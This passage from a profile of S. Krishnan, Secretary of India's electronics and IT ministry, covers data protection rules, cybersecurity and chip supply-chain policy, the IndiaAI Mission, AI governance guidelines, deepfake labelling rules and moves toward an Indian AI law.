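In August 2023, weeks before Krishnan took charge, Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act after almost five years of drafts and consultations. A company must have a person's consent to use their data, except for purposes listed in the Act, such as medical emergencies. People can ask to see, correct or erase their data. A Data Protection Board investigates breaches and can impose fines of up to Rs 250 crore.

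Most of the Act could not take effect until the ministry had written detailed rules. It published a draft in January 2025 and the final rules that November, more than two years after the Act. The provisions setting up the board applied at once. Consent managers, firms through which people can give and withdraw consent in one place, could register a year later. Companies had 18 months, until May 2027, to meet their main obligations. Krishnan is due to retire the following month, so he would leave soon after enforcement of those obligations begins.

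Journalists and transparency campaigners object that the data protection law weakens the public's right to government information. India's Right to Information Act of 2005 let officials withhold personal information if it had nothing to do with any public activity or interest, or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. Even then, they had to release it if a larger public interest justified it. The data protection law replaced that clause with a plain exemption for personal information, and the government brought the change into force with the rules in November 2025. Critics say that almost any record of wrongdoing contains somebody's name. They fear officials will refuse to release lists of welfare recipients, for example, which local activists use to find people who are missing from the rolls or should not be on them.

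Vaishnaw replied in April 2025 that personal details would remain public where other laws require the government to publish them. The ministry adds that another section of the 2005 Act still lets officials release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. Both points are correct, but they do not fully answer the criticism. Officials used to need a privacy reason to refuse a request, and now they can refuse because the information is personal. The applicant must then convince them, or an appeals body, that the public interest is stronger.

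Krishnan bears little responsibility for this change, because Parliament had approved it before he arrived. It is fairer to ask him about the long wait for the rules, since writing them was the ministry's job. But the minister decided when to publish them, and the reasons for the delay may have been political.

### Cybersecurity and supply chains

At an industry summit on 3 July 2026, Krishnan said that at least 15% of the government's IT budget should go to cybersecurity, according to IANS's *Should allocate 15 pc of IT budget to cybersecurity* (2026). He argued that engineers should build security into systems from the start. He asked companies to buy Indian security products and to report attacks promptly to CERT-In so that others could learn from them.

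Ten days later, at the release of a report on threats to banks and payment firms, he called cybersecurity an "enterprise-wide systemic risk", The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026) reported. He meant that organisations should manage cybersecurity together with privacy and their ability to keep operating. He distinguished between fraud against individuals, ransomware attacks on organisations, and cyber warfare that can damage governments and national infrastructure.

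The 15% figure was a recommendation. A fixed share is easy to check, and it protects the security budget in departments that would rather spend on new services. But a department that holds tax or health records needs more protection than one that runs an information website, and a department can reach 15% by buying products it does not use well.

On 24 September he told the Public Affairs Forum of India, an association of corporate affairs professionals, that India should aim for "mutually assured disruption" in supply chains. The phrase plays on mutually assured destruction, the doctrine that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

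He began with the risk that other countries will refuse to sell India a technology it needs, which he said had happened recently. Even friendly countries may hold back supplies when they are worried about their own, according to Business Standard's *India must build chip capacity to guard against tech denial* (2026). He argued that an economy of India's size could therefore no longer depend entirely on global supply chains for electronics and chips.

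Krishnan argued that India should keep buying the best foreign technology while building enough capacity to keep going if supplies stopped, according to IANS's *India needs ‘mutually assured disruption’ strategy to counter tech denial* (2026). He considered it unrealistic for India to make everything itself. He said it should also become so important in some parts of the supply chain that it could cause a disruption of its own, which would make other countries hesitate to cut it off.

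The first half of this is a sensible precaution, and the chip and components schemes are a start. The second half is much harder, because to deter anyone, India would need to make something its customers could not quickly buy elsewhere. The chip packaging it now does is available in several other Asian countries. India's large share of the world's chip designers may give it more influence, but many of those designers work for foreign companies. Krishnan himself estimates that India needs ten to fifteen years to become a serious chip producer.

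Deterrence also works better against a deliberate ban than against a shortage. A friendly government that is short of chips for its own factories may hold them back whatever India threatens, and then only stocks or domestic production would help. Deterrence is also in some tension with the goal of openness. Foreign companies have been moving production to India partly to avoid depending on China, and they may be less keen if Indian officials talk about using the same kind of leverage. Krishnan said India should be able to cause disruption if the situation warranted it, and he wanted that ability for protection.

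### How long he will stay

Krishnan's term is due to end in June 2027. The speculation that he might return to Tamil Nadu earlier as Chief Secretary had some basis, because two officers who entered the IAS after him had held that post. N. Muruganandam, who swapped jobs with Krishnan in 2021, was Chief Secretary until April 2026, when the Election Commission replaced him with Sai Kumar for the state election, according to Indian Masterminds.

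The state's request for a three-month extension for Sai Kumar seemed to end the matter. In July the state gave him six months, until 28 February 2027, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Tamil Nadu* (2026). But by September the new state government, led by Chief Minister C. Joseph Vijay's TVK party, was looking for a replacement. Rajendran, Ahmed and Prasanna (2026), in *TVK government looking for a new Chief Secretary?*, attributed this to Sai Kumar's support for Union-backed schools that teach three languages, a sensitive issue in Tamil Nadu. On 2 December the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar reported strong competition for the post and said the extension would end in January, not February.

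The vacancy that Krishnan seemed to have missed may therefore open while he is still in service. He is still unlikely to return, because he would reach retirement age after only about four or five months as Chief Secretary, and the state would then need an extension for him too. He was still Secretary of MeitY on 4 December 2026, when IANS's *India must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge* (2026) reported his call for India to develop its own robotics products. If he stays until June 2027, he will have run the ministry for three years and nine months, and will leave before the first fab is due to open.

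## AI policy and his public statements on its risks

India had no law on artificial intelligence when Krishnan took over the ministry in September 2023, and it still had none in early December 2026. In 2025 he defended relying on existing laws, but in July 2026 he said the time had probably come to look at a separate AI law.

### The March 2024 advisory

The ministry's first concern was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings and videos made with AI. It sent online platforms an advisory about them on 26 December 2023. On 1 March 2024, it told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users, according to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*. It also suggested a pop-up warning users that a model could be wrong.

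The permission requirement lasted two weeks. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that left it out, "presumably due to industry concerns", according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) took the reversal as evidence that the government could adapt quickly. Another explanation is that the ministry could not have enforced the requirement. Every chatbot of the time made things up, so officials could have called any of them unreliable and would have had to judge them one by one. Advisories are also not binding rules under Indian law, as IAPP noted.

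### The IndiaAI Mission

On 7 March, between the two advisories, the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission. Its budget is Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, according to a minister's answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament.

The mission's main project is shared computing. Private partners supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and the government subsidises their use by start-ups and researchers. PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* lists six other parts. The government will support Indian models, including ones that handle images and sound as well as text. It will open up datasets that contain no personal information, fund applications for problems that ministries and states put forward, finance start-ups and expand AI courses. The last part, Safe and Trusted AI, funds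 safety tools and checklists.

The original goal was at least 10,000 GPUs. By February 2026 the mission had more than 38,000 and was aiming for 100,000, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's Press Information Bureau. The mission's data platform held over 9,500 datasets and 273 models. These totals are impressive for two years' work, but they are a poor guide to quality, because a new GPU can do several times the work of an old one and a model can be very small.

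The budget is about a twelfth of what the Cabinet later approved for Semicon 2.0, and it has to cover all seven parts. It can probably support good models for Indian languages and specialised uses, but it is far too small to produce rivals to the best American models.

### The governance guidelines

The ministry published its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them after a public consultation on an earlier draft. The other members, listed in the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), included officials, a Microsoft researcher, a technology lawyer and the co-founder of a software industry think tank, but nobody from a consumer group or a trade union.

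The committee chose to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. For instance, if a bank's lending software discriminated against some applicants, the Reserve Bank of India would deal with it as the banking regulator. The committee adapted seven principles from an earlier Reserve Bank report, including "Innovation over Restraint", which means that regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal.

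In *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the committee argued that existing laws could handle many of the risks, citing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer protection, and the civil and criminal codes. It also wanted the government to review these laws and amend them where AI had exposed gaps. The table lists the main ones, based on the Press Information Bureau explainer.

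| Existing law | What it covers | Open question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Act, 2000 | Cyber offences and the liability of online platforms | Who is liable: the developer, the company deploying the system or the user |
| IT Rules, 2021 | Complaints to platforms and removal of content | How to prove where a piece of content came from |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Consent and the use of personal data | How its principles apply to training a model |
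| Copyright law | Use of protected works | Whether developers may train models on them |

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. The AI Safety Institute, which the IndiaAI Mission had already set up, would test systems, draft standards and do research. None of the three would impose penalties, because enforcement would stay with the regulators for each sector.

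The committee expected companies to obey existing law, but its further requests were mostly voluntary. It said companies should adopt codes and standards, publish reports on the risks of their systems, and give people a way to complain about harm. Sector regulators might later require some of these measures. The committee advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, thereby rejecting the general use of the kind of permission the ministry had demanded in March 2024.

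The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". It put new laws in the long-term part of its action plan, to be written if new risks and capabilities required them. At the launch, Krishnan likewise said the government would use existing legislation wherever possible and had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation at that stage, according to Mondaq's *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines*.

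Analytics Insight's *India Adopts Hands-Off AI Governance to Boost Innovation* quoted Krishnan as saying that legislation would be required later, depending on risks and capabilities, and that the government would act swiftly if the need became urgent. In another press report, which Nilesh Singit reposted, he promised that the government would "not be found wanting" if the need arose.

Krishnan gave his clearest reason for caring about safety in his foreword to the guidelines, where he presented safety mainly as a condition for wide use of AI. He wrote that without strong trust and safety measures, risks to society might hold back adoption and undermine the government's spending on computing and skills. He also called it a critical challenge that a few global players held most of the world's computing power, data and models.

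Nobody can enforce a voluntary promise, as the government's own press office conceded in the February 2026 explainer. The office also acknowledged that liability is unclear and that people often have no effective way to complain. Existing law was a weaker safeguard than it sounded, because companies' main obligations under the data protection law had not yet taken effect.

Jitin Prasada, the ministry's junior minister, answered that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI and take an approach based on risk and evidence, according to the ANI news agency's *India AI Governance Guidelines*. This is hard to reconcile with the text, because the guidelines are not binding and any restriction on a high-risk system has to come from another law or a sector regulator. The ministry also argued that laws were only part of the solution. It was funding research at the Indian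 Institutes of Technology on tools to detect deepfakes and protect privacy, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Such tools can help regulators, but they do not determine who is liable when something goes wrong.

### Labelling rules and the New Delhi summit

The ministry was much stricter about deepfakes. It had already proposed making platforms label AI-generated content when the guidelines came out, and in February 2026 the government amended the IT Rules. The new rules define synthetic content as AI-created or altered audio and video that appears real. They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms such as X and Instagram must remove synthetic content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

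The government later proposed that labels stay visible for the whole length of a video. This would close a loophole, since anyone can cut out a label that appears only in the opening seconds. But someone who uses a fake for fraud, such as by imitating a relative's voice, will not label it, so much depends on whether platforms can detect synthetic content themselves. The three-hour limit addresses how quickly fakes spread, but it leaves platforms almost no time to question a mistaken or politically motivated order.

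The same month, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, one of a series of international meetings that began in Britain in 2023 with a focus on AI safety. India chose the broader themes of people, planet and progress. For the summit, the Press Information Bureau presented the governance guidelines again in an explainer. It lists loss of control over AI systems as a risk and recommends mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors, one of the few measures the guidelines would make compulsory.

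### Access to foreign models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, to restrict foreigners' use of two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Krishnan was in Washington that month for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries cooperating on chip and AI supply chains. ANI reported his response in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He had asked American officials how reliable their technology would be, and said India could not build public services on models that might disappear because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He said the officials had explained how they would ensure that trusted partners kept access.

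India wanted Anthropic's AI model Mythos particularly for cybersecurity. On 13 July Krishnan said that the model had found weaknesses in widely used software that people had missed or had thought too minor or expensive to fix. The government was negotiating for access with Anthropic and the US authorities. Krishnan acknowledged that export controls were an obstacle, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

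In the meantime, CERT-In had set up a "war room" that used other models to find and fix software flaws. Krishnan called this a dry run for Mythos. The other models offered an estimated 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities, but IANS did not report how this was measured. The figure may overstate how useful they are, because defenders are most likely to have missed the flaws that only the best model can find.

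That same day, at the release of the report on threats to banks and payment firms, Krishnan said India had "no other option" but to build domestic capacity in AI models, data and computing. The Pioneer reported his reasoning that security threats were growing and a country that relied on others for its AI would be vulnerable. Less than three weeks earlier, he had said in Washington that both governments accepted that no country could build the whole AI ecosystem alone. The two positions are compatible if domestic capacity means a fallback for essential services, but not if it means replacing foreign models, which the IndiaAI budget rules out. He later explained "mutually assured disruption" in chips as a similar fallback.

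An Indian model that is somewhat worse than the best would still be a useful fallback, because it can keep a tax helpline or a translation service running after a cutoff. But it cannot do much for cybersecurity if attackers have a better one.

Krishnan said that AI lets attackers mount more sophisticated attacks but also helps defenders detect and respond to them faster. The report he was releasing, co-written by CERT-In and the security company SISA, was gloomier. It warned that people with few resources could now do at machine speed what once took specialist teams weeks, and that attackers' capabilities were developing faster than many defences and regulations. SISA sells security services and so has a commercial interest in alarm, but the argument is plausible. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all, and many organisations are slow to install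 fixes.

### Jobs

India's large IT and outsourcing industry does much of the routine programming and office work that AI can increasingly do. On 5 June 2026, Krishnan told the industry there was no reason to fear AI and urged it to apply the technology in manufacturing, farming, health care and education, according to Daily Excelsior's *IT secretary urges industry to grab AI opportunity, deploy solutions across sectors* (2026).

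He gave his reasons on 9 July at a conference for global capability centres, the kind of multinational company office he had hoped to attract to Tamil Nadu. Companies around the world were spending heavily on models and data centres but were slow to use AI in their own work. Krishnan saw this as an opportunity for India, whose engineers could adapt AI to particular businesses and make the country the AI solutions capital of the world. The Pioneer's *Skilling vital in India’s goal of becoming AI solutions capital* (2026) reported that automation would take over lower-level tasks and people would move to more valuable ones. Krishnan said that putting AI into use would still require people.

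This is a reasonable strategy for a country that cannot outspend the leading AI companies, but it is less reassuring about employment. Companies need help now partly because AI is difficult to install, and better AI may do more of that work itself. Even if firms still need people, one experienced engineer may replace several juniors, and young graduates would lose the routine jobs in which they learn the trade. Krishnan said India's success would depend on retraining, and that the government was working on it with industry bodies.

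The Union and state governments had introduced tax and labour reforms to attract capability centres, and Krishnan said it was time to measure what the reforms had achieved. If growth had not picked up, he wanted to know whether worries about AI were the reason.

### Towards an AI law

Krishnan announced his change of position on AI legislation at a cybersecurity event in Delhi on 3 July 2026. He argued that existing law had dealt adequately with the first problems, such as deepfakes and labour issues, because the ministry could make new rules under it, but he said that now "we may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

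The first half of this is more convincing for deepfakes, on which the ministry had written detailed rules, than for labour. He was vague on the second half. In the remarks that Kumar and The Pioneer reported, he did not name a new threat that existing law could not handle. He said that officials could prepare a draft law but that he could not say when it would come out. Vaishnaw had said in June that a new legal framework might be necessary because the current IT law long predated the recent surge in AI.

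In a television interview that Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) covered on 19 July, Krishnan said that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now controlling access to some of the most capable AI models. He wanted binding guardrails for AI platforms that would not stifle innovation. He called this a fine line, because the law had to keep up with the technology, and said the work would take time.

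His American example supports a bigger change than he acknowledged. The 2025 guidelines did not regulate the underlying technology, whereas the US controls applied to particular models because of what they could do. If India followed that reasoning, it would need someone to assess a model before banks, hospitals or the public used it, and no sector regulator has that job. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), an August column, called frontier AI a systemic risk to operations and geopolitics and argued that India needed stronger evaluation and oversight.

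India's bargaining position limits what such a law could do. The leading models come from abroad, so India can set conditions for selling them to Indians but has little say in how companies train them. India is also asking for earlier and more reliable access to these models, and a slow approval process would make that access harder to get.

Krishnan does not appear to have spoken publicly about loss of control or catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

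No bill has followed Krishnan's July remarks. On 8 October Vaishnaw said he would ask the ministry for a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its most important subject, and that industry must take the main responsibility for managing the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he said that AI's risks now justified a law and that consultations would start within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

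The consultation paper was about four weeks overdue on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the delay on advances in AI models. The newspaper linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced the day before that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

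The ministry could publish the consultation paper and update its proposals later, since the paper only asks for opinions. Revising a paper on AI safety after news like that makes sense, but more advances will follow. After the consultation, officials still have to draft a bill and take it through the Cabinet and Parliament. Even if that goes much faster than it did for the data protection law, an AI law would probably come after Krishnan has retired.
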